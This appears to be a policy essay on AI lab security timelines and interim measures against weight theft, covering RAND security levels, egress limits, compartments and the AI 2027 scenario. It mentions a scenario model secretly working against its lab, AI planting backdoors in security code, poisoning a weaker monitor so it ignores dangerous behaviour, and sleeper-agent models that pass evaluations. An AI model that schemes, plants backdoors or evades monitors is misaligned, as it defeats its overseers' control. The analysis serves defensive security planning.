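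AI could reduce that work by rewriting code as well as inspecting it. The IFP essay proposes tools that replace insecure components with verified ones while keeping the software's functions. It also recommends more formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. AI is well suited to writing these proofs because a simple program can check them, so no one needs to trust the model that wrote them. AI could particularly help with the SL5 sites that RAND has designed for running finished models, since their most important components depend on such proofs.

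Code that nobody has proved correct is harder to trust. Dean points out that an AI with its own aims could hide backdoors in security software it is asked to write, and that by then AI may be writing most of that software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outsiders could plant material designed to fool the AI systems that review and harden code. A lab that uses AI to save a year of programming may have to spend part of that year checking the code.

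Dean tentatively expects the balance to move towards defenders through 2028. If he is right, AI will eventually make security easier, but the labs would first have to get through 2027 and early 2028, when several of the forecasts place automation.

### What AI can't shorten

AI can save the most time on code, documents or designs that someone can test quickly. It can look for bugs, draft proofs, simulate attacks and help security staff sort through alerts. It may also speed up research on detecting poisoned training data, but Thiergart and colleagues think this requires a breakthrough, which nobody can schedule.

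AI can improve the plans for a shielded building, but a contractor still has to pour the concrete and install the power supply.

AI can help engineers design and check chips, but the security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the supplier sends it to the factory. The factory then needs time to make the chip, and the lab has to test samples before accepting a delivery.

Vetting depends on interviews, laws and government agencies. A model can read an applicant's forms in seconds, but vetting still has to wait for former employers to respond.

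The time needed for construction and chip production limits how much AI could shorten the schedule. RAND doesn't break down its five-year estimate, but as a rough illustration, suppose it consisted of 24 months of research and software work, followed by 36 months of construction and chip production. If AI tripled the speed of the research and software work, the total would fall from 60 months to 44. A lab that started in December 2026 would finish in August 2030 instead of December 2031. Even if AI did that work instantly, the lab would finish in December 2029, well after three of the four automation dates.

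AI could save more time if it let the lab avoid the slow work. For instance, it might verify enough code to make existing chips acceptable. But the lab would have to decide on that design change before it could rely on the time saved.

### How comparisons go wrong

Changing the milestone can make the answer reassuring or alarming. The experts' median for AGI is 2050, more than 20 years after SL5 at the end of 2028. OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, 27 months before SL5. Both subtractions are correct, but neither is very informative about an automated coder. The columns in the table of gaps also use different milestones, so the difference between March 2028 and mid-2028 doesn't measure a disagreement about one event.

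The five years should also be counted from when a lab starts the slow work, not from when the estimate was published. Counted from RAND's report, they end in May 2029, 13 months before mid-2030. If a lab has done none of the slow work by December 2026, they end in December 2031, 18 months after mid-2030.

This has already happened with easier measures. RAND (2024) said its report's most urgent steps, including programmes against insider threats, were feasible within a year, so a reader would have expected them by May 2025. The Free Press Journal reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. RAND may still have been right that the steps were feasible within a year.

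A target date can be too early or too late as a forecast. Foresight Institute's speaker profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes the SL5 Task Force's work as an effort to "increase the probability" that labs are protected against state attacks by 2028. The goal is sensible, but it doesn't come with an estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

OpenAI's March 2028 date and the task force's date are both targets, so either could slip. If both slip by a year, the gap between them stays the same, but if only the security target does, the gap grows by a year. OpenAI says it met its previous target, for the research intern, on time, whereas the task force's date may already have slipped. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

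Activation time is easy to overlook because "ready by 2028" can mean either that SL5 is working or that a lab could start switching it on. Including activation time lengthens the gap after OpenAI's date from nine months to 15. The lab can avoid this delay by deciding to activate SL5 six months before its preparations end, but it would have to decide before it has the model that would convince everyone that SL5 is needed.

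### The latest dates for starting

A lab can subtract the lead time from the automation date to find the latest month it could start and still have SL5 working in time.

The task force doesn't give a lead time in months, but one can be estimated from its draft. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that labs had to start immediately to keep SL5 possible by 2028/2029. The end of 2028 was 33 months away, which gives a lead time of 33 months, or 39 with activation.

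| Work remaining | Lead time | End of 2027 | March 2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency effort from SL3 | 12 months | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | June 2029 |
| SL3 first, then the emergency effort | 18 to 24 months | December 2025 to June 2026 | March to September 2026 | June to December 2026 | June to December 2028 |
| The task force's preparations, with activation during the last six months | 33 months | March 2025 | June 2025 | September 2025 | September 2027 |
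| The task force's preparations, then activation | 39 months | September 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | March 2027 |
| RAND's five years | 60 months | December 2022 | March 2023 | June 2023 | June 2025 |

A lab that has not begun the slow work by December 2026 has missed most of these dates. It can still be ready for automation in 2028 if the emergency estimate is right, but it would have to rely on a government commitment within about six months and on existing chips. Without an emergency effort, its best remaining chance is that automation doesn't come until mid-2030. Even then, the lab would have to start the slow work by March 2027 if activation comes after the preparations.

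A lab that has missed the latest start date still has reason to start soon. If it begins the 39 months of work in December 2026, it will finish in March 2030, two years after OpenAI's target. Each further month of delay would widen that gap by a month and, if automation comes in mid-2030, use up one of the three months the lab would have to spare.

A lab that is unsure whether AI will speed up its programming should commit to the buildings, chips and vetting first. If AI does help, the lab can make up lost time on the software, but a secure data centre ordered a year late will probably open a year late.

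## Judging what follows if security arrives too late

If a lab's defences start working a year late, they protect every model it trains from then on, but not the models it finished during that year, of which there will probably be several. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, argues that secure chips, secure data centres and clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations. Epoch AI lists three versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released about ten weeks apart, between late November 2025 and mid-April 2026. At that pace, a lab would finish about five models during a year's delay.

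### What later defences can't undo

A lab that loses a model's weights is in much the same position as the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that this loss of control is permanent.

However, a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. An employee of Apollo Research pointed out in 2025 that governments with the best intelligence services don't want terrorists to have such a model. So a lab that can stop criminals, but not a top-priority state operation, still reduces the number of people who could end up with its model.

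The damage from a stolen model may also fade as the model ages. Suppose a rival is eight months behind the lab when it steals the lab's best model. If the rival uses the copy only for hacking, it gains about eight months, because its own model would have been as good by then. But if it uses the copy for research, it can build better models and keep some of that gain after the copy is out of date. Stolen algorithmic secrets have the same lasting effect.

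A late upgrade may not remove an intruder who is already inside. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, so a lab that moves to a hardened network should assume someone has access to the old one. If the lab moves its code, user accounts and equipment to the new network without checking or rebuilding them, it may bring the intruder's access along. An employee who leaks secrets can also keep leaking them after the upgrade if the new vetting doesn't catch them.

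### A worked example of a late response

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's security forecast supplements, is a fictional month-by-month account of a late response, involving an American lab called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent. Its pace of AI progress in 2027 is roughly its writers' median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

By January 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, has tripled the pace of the lab's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and briefs the government in February. The government adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but these come too late. Chinese spies and hackers use an employee's administrator access to get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2. They extract encryption keys from Nvidia's confidential computing system, take about 4% of the weights from each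 server and send everything out in under two hours.

An AI system that monitors traffic notices the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because DeepCent has already isolated its networks. In May, the government requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months.

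One spy remains after this lockdown and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when the government catches the spy by wiretapping employees. By then China knows the design of OpenBrain's next model and the plans for the one after that.

Each step depends on an assumption:

| Step in the scenario | Assumption | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 is worth stealing | AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027 | Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times in October 2026 |
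| China steals it | Spies already have administrator access, and confidential computing has a usable flaw | Participants in a poll by Dean largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030 |
| The lab notices at once | The thieves choose speed over secrecy, and the monitoring works | Dean expects the government to find out within a month |
| The government intervenes | Officials treat the theft as an emergency | Dean's workshop polls suggest that labs would need government help to reach SL5, not that they would get it |
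| The lockdown removes most spies | The government can vet most staff within two months | Thiergart says American clearances take too long for the AI industry |

The details of the theft don't fit together well. Dean writes that the main challenge of WSL3 is to restrict fast internet connections out of the data centre. OpenBrain has supposedly reached SL3, yet its data centre can still send out about 100 gigabytes a second. If the lab had limited outgoing traffic to 390 kilobytes a second, as in the earlier example, stealing the three terabytes would have taken about three months.

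But a slow theft could be worse for the lab if nobody notices it. In *AI 2027*, the emergency response begins because the thieves set off an alarm. Brundage writes that a company with lax security may never find out about a theft, and that the public may not hear about it even if the company does. If a theft goes undiscovered, the 12 months of emergency work may never start.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes another future, in which several American labs are closely matched. China steals Agent-2 in that scenario too. This only weakly supports the first scenario, because the same group published both.

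The thief also needs computing power and skill to profit from the weights. In the scenario, DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Russia also steals algorithmic secrets, but gets little from them because it has no major AI project.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, suggests that the thief could save on chips through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the stolen one. The smaller model would need fewer chips to run, but the thief would still need chips for research experiments.

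### If rivals catch up anyway

Even perfect security wouldn't prevent rivals from building an equally capable model. The Apollo Research employee expects other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, to develop AGI less than a year after the first company does. If so, security would only delay these rivals, and the delay would help only if someone used it well.

The author sees a few ways this could turn out well. It might be safe for many groups to have AGI. If it isn't, something has to stop the others within the year, such as a government that shuts down frontier development or a leading company that buys out its competitors. Or a few groups could have AGI, as long as they protect it and something keeps it from spreading further. If AGI comes soon, the author thinks only strong intervention by the US government could keep it from reaching several groups.

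This argument probably understates the value of security, because the author expects theft to help the rivals catch up. If labs prevented those thefts, the rivals might need more than a year to do so.

Recent measurements suggest "within a year" is a reasonable guess, at least for models that developers have released. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison of cyber capabilities, from October.

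| Models compared with the frontier | What the comparison covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
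| DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including cyber, software and mathematics | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |

It isn't clear whether the rivals are catching up. AISI had measured a longer lag in cyber capabilities, six to 10 months, for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025.

How Chinese and American models compare also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests in July. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which K3 was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. CAISI cautions that it estimated K3's cyber capability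 from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so that result is less certain than those for other models.

A rival can also seem closer than it is when its lag is measured in months. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so a rival that gained the points at OpenAI's pace would need more than eight months to catch up, not four. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that because developers release models at intervals, the estimated lag depends on which models the analyst compares or how they estimate progress between releases.

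### The lag behind unreleased models

These figures are a poor guide to how far rivals are behind a lab's internal models, which are the ones a thief would most want. If a lab uses a model for six months before it releases anything as good, a rival four months behind the released models is 10 months behind the internal one. If the rival also has an unreleased model that is two months ahead of its public one, the gap shrinks to eight months.

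Nobody outside the labs can confirm such numbers, but they could be large. METR traced the recent acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models. A lab that steals one of these could gain much more than the public lag suggests, especially if internal models speed up the research behind their successors. AISI also warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, and none of the measured lags is specific to AI research.

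How much a theft changes the race therefore depends on how quickly the rival would have caught up without it. *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argues that a large American lead was already unlikely if powerful AI came soon, because security was weak and China would probably steal American models and secrets. DeepSeek's progress did little to change that expectation. By the same reasoning, China's domestic progress matters more if American labs can prevent theft, and a lab whose rivals are only weeks behind has less of a lead to lose to theft.

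### What a lab loses with its lead

Safety work would suffer most clearly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in September 2027 that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. They ask to stop using it until they understand what is wrong. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

If the investigation took three months, a lab with an eight-month lead could finish it and still be five months ahead, assuming its rivals kept their pace. A lab with a two-month lead would fall a month behind. The lab might still be right to stop, but its managers would have a much stronger reason to keep going. With a shorter lead, a deliberate slowdown would also be more likely to put a lab behind its rivals.

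A theft could even release a lab from a safety promise. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay a model while it has a significant lead, but that promise would no longer apply if the company learned that a competitor had copied the model.

If a model is stolen, the rest of the world loses time to prepare. AISI describes the lag behind closed models as time for defenders to use the best systems before others get similar cyber capabilities without the safeguards. A thief who copies a model straight after training can have it months before the lab shares it with defenders. Those months matter because attackers can now work quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

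The effect on bargaining is less clear. A country with a large lead can offer to slow down or share its technology if its rivals accept limits, but that offer is worth less to rivals who already have the model. Brundage adds that nobody can govern a technology that keeps spreading, or agree on safety practices without knowing who has it. A state that has secretly stolen a model could sign an agreement to limit training and keep using its copy.

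But a leader may not want to use its bargaining power. A lead makes it easier to get a good agreement, but it also tempts the leader to try to win without one. In *AI 2027*, China has a strong interest in an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but its diplomatic approaches to the United States fail.

### Would a smaller lead be safer?

Someone who worries about concentrated power might welcome a smaller lead. If one lab had AI systems far beyond everyone else's, its managers or its government could become too powerful for anyone to check. In *AI 2027*, the White House starts to worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and sets up a committee to oversee it. A rival with an equally capable model might prevent either the company or the American government from dominating.

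Some evidence also suggests that wider access can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

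The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, but not for letting someone steal a research model. A theft gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, and the thief will probably keep it secret, so hospitals gain nothing. Theft also doesn't stop the thief's own government from using AI to dominate its citizens. A lab or government that wants to spread power can choose who gets access and on what conditions.

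The opposing view is more convincing if the leading lab's managers would have raced ahead instead of using their lead for safety. Losing the lead would then prevent little safety work and may make it harder for them to dominate. But the theft would still create another copy of the model that the lab doesn't control, and the thief may be even less careful with it.

### Sabotage without theft

Sabotage could cause a catastrophe even if the lab never loses its weights. The Apollo Research employee points out that a lab can tightly limit what leaves an isolated network, because useful experimental results are small. It is much harder to limit what comes in, because researchers need large amounts of outside data for training and experiments.

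Suppose a lab doesn't fully trust its best model and uses a weaker one to check its work. An attacker could poison the weaker model's training data with examples that teach it to ignore a certain kind of dangerous behaviour. If the stronger model then behaved that way, the weaker one would miss it.

A well-behaved model might not be much safer. The author expects a lab to watch such a model less closely, which would leave the attacker more room to change its behaviour. Since simple prompts can already get models to ignore their training, the author guesses that a capable attacker would find it much easier to corrupt one running copy of a model than to steal the weights.

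That guess is plausible but untested. The attacker has to get the right data into the right training run, and the effect has to survive the lab's later training. But a lab can't rely on its tests to catch every case. The Cipher Brief mentions experiments in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models that appeared harmless during evaluations but behaved maliciously afterwards.

The author expects attackers to be more interested in theft than sabotage. That is probably right for a state that wants to use the model, but a state that can't catch up may prefer to slow its rival down. In *AI 2027*, the United States tries to sabotage DeepCent as soon as it discovers the theft.

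A late security upgrade doesn't remove sabotage that has already succeeded. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model, the lab will move it to the hardened site with the weights. The backdoor could then affect later models if the lab uses the corrupted one to write their training data or check their behaviour. The lab would have to inspect those models very carefully or retrain them from data it trusts, which could take months and use up much of its remaining lead.

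### The harm of a sudden lockdown

A lab that discovers a theft has good reason to tighten security quickly, but rushing can also do harm. In *AI 2027*, most employees get their clearances in time, but the company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. It removes the last group because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The remaining spy isn't a Chinese national, so a company that screened people mainly by nationality could lose many loyal employees and still miss the spy.

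In the scenario, these losses set the lab back only somewhat because AI already does most of its work. They would set a real lab back more if the lockdown came before AI could choose research directions and judge the results. Many labs rely so heavily on foreign staff that even suspending them briefly could halt some projects.

Firing people who worry about safety is especially risky because they are among the most likely to notice that a model is misbehaving and to object when managers ignore the problem. In *AI 2027*, safety researchers assemble the evidence against Agent-4, and the public learns of it only because someone leaks their memo. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the lab's work. In the scenario, the British government doesn't know about the most capable models because OpenBrain promised to share models only before deployment and counted only external releases as deployment.

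A lab in a hurry may also replace outside software with its own. The Apollo Research employee warns that new internal tools tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public ones, because fewer people have used them. Hiring many engineers to write the tools would also give more people a chance to plant a flaw. Researchers who suddenly can't do their work will ask for exceptions, and each one can reopen a route the lockdown was meant to close.

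The political response could be dangerous too. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the United States and China both move military forces around Taiwan. By August, American officials have asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. These events are guesses, but a government that discovers a theft may have to decide how to respond before it knows what the thief took or how much they can do with it.

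## Choosing interim measures inside the lab

A lab can avoid much of the harm of a sudden lockdown by tightening its security in stages, before a theft forces it to hurry. No measure it could adopt now would reliably stop a top-priority state operation. But several would make a theft slower, more expensive or easier to notice, and most don't need new buildings or chips.

The table lists seven measures in the order a lab could reasonably start them. Central storage, access limits and restricted interfaces are part of RAND's SL3, and RAND's later guide to that level allows six to 12 months for all the SL3 controls. The table's lead times are rough estimates because published schedules rarely give a separate time for each measure.

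| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Rough lead time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Hackers and insiders who find a forgotten copy | Weeks to months | Researchers lose convenient local copies |
| Fewer people with access | Insiders, and hackers who take over staff accounts | Weeks to months, longer with thorough vetting | Slower work for everyone who loses access |
| Interfaces that hide the weights | Staff who may use the model but want to copy it | Several months | Rewriting research tools |
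| Hardware limits on outgoing data | Anyone who steals weights over the network, including states | Months | Less room for data-heavy experiments and customer traffic |
| Confidential computing | Data-centre staff, and hackers who control the surrounding computer | Months with current chips, years for protection against physical attack | Less freedom to change code |
| Compartments for secrets | Single insiders, and hackers inside one team's systems | Months for basic rules, years for isolated facilities | Fewer shared ideas |
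| A separate cluster for research models | Attackers in the ordinary research and customer networks | Months in an existing building, longer in a new one | Less computing power for the best model |

### Fewer copies of the weights

At SL2, RAND allows researchers to copy weights to another server if the lab protects every copy to the same standard. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. A new full copy, for a second data centre for example, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

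It makes sense to search for copies early because the other measures protect only the copies the lab knows about. A data limit on the main cluster doesn't protect a copy on a research server with an ordinary internet connection. The search can miss files that nobody thinks of as copies, such as partial versions saved during training, a version adapted for one experiment, or a compressed version that needs less computing power to run.

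### Fewer people with access

RAND's SL3 benchmark caps the number of people who may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. RAND's experts disagreed about how low such caps should be.

A shorter access list is less likely to include someone who is compromised, meaning that they pass information to an attacker by choice or under pressure. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one person on a list of 200 is compromised is then about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

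| People with access | Chance of at least one compromised person, at 0.5% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |

The two rates come from Dean, who starts from 0.5% and expects a peak of 1%. He forecasts that the leading American lab will cut the number of people with broad access to its newest secrets from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 100 by the end of 2027. He thinks it can do so partly because AI will do much of the research by then.

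The calculation assumes that people are compromised independently of one another. In practice, a spy may recruit a friend, or a weakness in the lab's vetting may let in several spies from the same service. For the same average rate of compromise, such clustering makes it more likely that the whole staff is loyal, but also that a lab with one spy has several.

Each person's risk of being compromised may also rise as the list gets shorter, because the attacker can concentrate on the people who remain. If a lab halves its list from 200 people to 100 and this doubles the risk for each of them from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of at least one compromised person stays at 63%. A shorter list therefore helps most if the lab also watches and supports the people on it more closely. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights. It cites a US Department of Defense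 report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Requiring two people to approve a copy can help even more. If 20 people each have a 1% chance of being compromised, there is an 18% chance that at least one is compromised but only about a 2% chance that at least two are. With 100 people, the chance of at least two rises to 26%. If the lab assigns the second approver, a spy can't simply pick an accomplice. Clusters of spies would weaken this protection, so the assumption that people are compromised independently matters even more here.

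### Using the weights without reading them

A lab can shorten its access list with less disruption if most researchers never need to see the weights. RAND describes several ways to arrange this.

The strictest software lets people use only functions that the security team has checked. A customer can send text and get text back. A researcher who wants to train the model further can send in data, see the output of the model's last layer, and send back a signal about how that output should change. The checks have to be thorough because a function that looks harmless can leak the whole model. Someone can extract every weight by repeatedly calling a function that reads a single weight, or by using a function that lets users choose how to score the model.

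Researchers who need more freedom can run any code they like inside a secure environment that lets out very little data. RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. But fifty researchers who used their full allowance would take out 600 GB a year, which is 30% of a two-terabyte model and far above the 1% limit. A lab that adopts individual allowances therefore needs a limit on the total too.

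For the most flexible work, RAND proposes a room where engineers can do anything with the weights, but no network cable leaves the room and nobody carries a device in or out. This relies on people being able to take out only a little data in their memories and notes. Such rooms are expensive to provide for many people, and guards may find it harder to spot small devices as technology improves.

These interfaces also limit what a hacker can do with a stolen password. The weak point is the people who can change the interface, so SL3 requires two people to approve each change. RAND stresses that no emergency command or forgotten route should let anyone bypass this approval. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

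### Limiting outgoing data

Limiting outgoing data, or egress, works even if the lab doesn't know how the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its connections.

To copy a 2 TB model in 60 days, a thief has to move about 33 GB a day, or 3 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can manage. If the lab caps all outgoing data at 1 GB a day, the same theft takes about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, even if the thief gets the whole allowance.

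That is too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. According to RAND, many models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight. If the lab stores its weights at 16 bits each, the thief needs only a quarter of the data, which would take 500 days to steal. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. Stealing that quarter at 4 bits per weight would take 125 days. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. The thief would then need 200 GB, which would take 200 days, and the lab would have to lower its cap to 100 MB a day to get back to 2,000 days.

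A software limit on outgoing data fails if an attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. For SL4, RAND therefore recommends a physical limit, such as a cable with a fixed maximum capacity, and suggests capping outgoing data at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2 TB model, that is about 270 MB a day. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to send out, and a copy one-tenth the size would take two. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately.

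*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It recommends also limiting data transfers between parts of the system inside the data centre, which would make it harder for a thief to gather the weights in one place. It also studies making the weights harder to compress and adding hidden marks that could help a lab recognise a stolen copy.

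RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical, and the answer probably depends on what the model is for. RAND estimates that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits a second. At that speed, 1 GB a day is enough for about 2,800 people to read for eight hours without a break, so the cap should hardly affect a lab that uses a model only internally and only for text and code. A model that sends 2,000 words a day to each of ten million customers would need a cap of at least 120 GB a day. That would be enough to copy out the full 2 TB in 17 days, or a version a tenth of the size in less than two. The 1 GB cap would also obstruct experiments that export large amounts of data about the model's internal calculations.

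*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a more recent paper, suggests ways to narrow this conflict. It argues that ordinary language compresses very well, while weights are generally harder to compress. A lab could therefore compress its answers before they leave the data centre and set a lower cap on outgoing data without giving customers less text. For the most capable models, the paper suggests having a weaker model write the text and get only very short answers from the stronger one. The stronger model would then need to send out very little data, though customers might get worse answers.

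*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a message leave the server only in reply to an incoming request. A malicious program inside the data centre then couldn't start sending data by itself, and an accomplice would have to pose as a user. The lab could make this harder with identity checks and traffic monitoring. According to the paper, Anthropic already limits outbound traffic.

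These limits do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which are small enough to send out under any practical cap or for a researcher to memorize. Small models are also hard to protect this way, since a thief could copy out a 20 GB model in 20 days under the same cap. RAND warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the lab needs guards, searches and encrypted disks whose keys are kept elsewhere.

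### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

Encryption protects weights on a disk or cable, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before using them, and someone who controls the computer can then read them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the processor.

RAND sets strict conditions for using confidential computing to protect model weights. The sealed part of the hardware must create the encryption key itself and never release it. It must run only code that the lab has checked and signed in advance. That code may return the model's answers but never the weights or the key. The hardware must also resist physical attacks.

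Commercial chips do not yet meet the physical requirement, but a lab can use them now as an extra layer against hackers and rely on guards to keep people away from the machines. The lab must check and sign new code before it can run, which slows researchers who change their code often. This protection fails if someone authorized to sign code approves a harmful program. A flaw in the chip would be worse, because the lab might have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

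### Compartments for algorithmic secrets

Limiting how much data a cable can carry won't keep ideas inside a lab, so the lab also has to limit the information each person and each system has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made this the central principle of their 2026 RAND report, which drew on 20 experts and a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They cite *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of methods could match a result with about a third of the chips otherwise needed.

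The report lists 44 ways to steal such methods, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six mostly exploit how easily ideas can be passed on, for instance by drawing them out of someone in conversation, hiring former employees or reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence (spies, bribes, pressure and careless talk). They also thought amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and the lab's former employees. Dean similarly suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough at labs in early 2025.

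Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as RAND's other scale:

| Level | How the lab divides its secrets | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special divisions | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted disks, set procedures for departing staff |
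| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords and lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, with limits built into the operating system | No outside AI coding assistants, strict rules for foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work, possibly housing on site |

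Compartments reduce what a spy can take, though they don't make a spy less likely. Suppose 100 people, each with a 1% chance of being compromised, work in five separate compartments of 20. The chance of at least one spy is still 63%, but the chance that any particular compartment has one is 18%, and the chance that all five do is about 0.02%. This again assumes independence, and also that nobody talks across compartments.

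Researchers talk to each other, and many good ideas come from combining the work of several teams. Managers also need an overview, so a few people will probably know most of the important secrets however carefully the lab divides them.

AI tools can also bypass the boundaries between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a lab's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Automated research could make this much worse, because a model that works for every team, or that is trained on all the lab's internal documents, could contain more of the lab's secrets than any employee knows. The report's ISL2 already includes control over which secrets go into training data. Without that control, a lab may carefully limit what each employee can access but still put all its secrets into one model.

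Labs can adopt most of ISL1 and ISL2 quickly. ISL3 is harder, but similar to what defence contractors already do. Higher levels may need shielded rooms, government help and years of preparation. A lab can also set different levels for its weights and its insights. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a lab aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. That seems a poor choice for a lab close to automating research, because its newest methods may be worth as much as its model.

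### A separate cluster for research models

A lab doesn't have to protect every model equally. It can put the model that speeds up its research on a separate group of computers, away from the machines that serve customers, and apply the strictest versions of the other measures there. Under RAND's SL4, the protected area can be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide one, though a more specialised service might.

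Researchers would send the model a task and get back text or code. Other machines would run the experiments, much as in the SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues. Little data would have to leave the model's cluster. Code for 10,000 experiments a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would total 200 MB, well below a cap of 1 GB. An intruder in the customer network or the ordinary research network would still have to break into the separate cluster to reach the weights.

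Keeping the research cluster separate makes the lab less flexible. It can't borrow chips from the customer cluster when demand is low, or lend out the research cluster's chips when researchers don't need them. Managers in a race will be tempted to run the research model temporarily on the larger customer cluster, which would end the separation.

The cluster protects the model better than it protects the research, because the code and results that leave it may contain the lab's newest secrets. Thiergart and colleagues also list a model's outputs as something to protect, since a thief could use them to train an imitation. An attacker who collects enough outputs may therefore get part of the model's value without its weights.

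### What security costs research

Any restriction that slows a thief can also slow researchers. A series of 20 one-day experiments, each depending on the last, takes 20 days, or 40 if each one needs an extra day for approval. Researchers also lose time when an alarm wrongly locks their account, and the restrictions can leave them with fewer colleagues to discuss a problem with.

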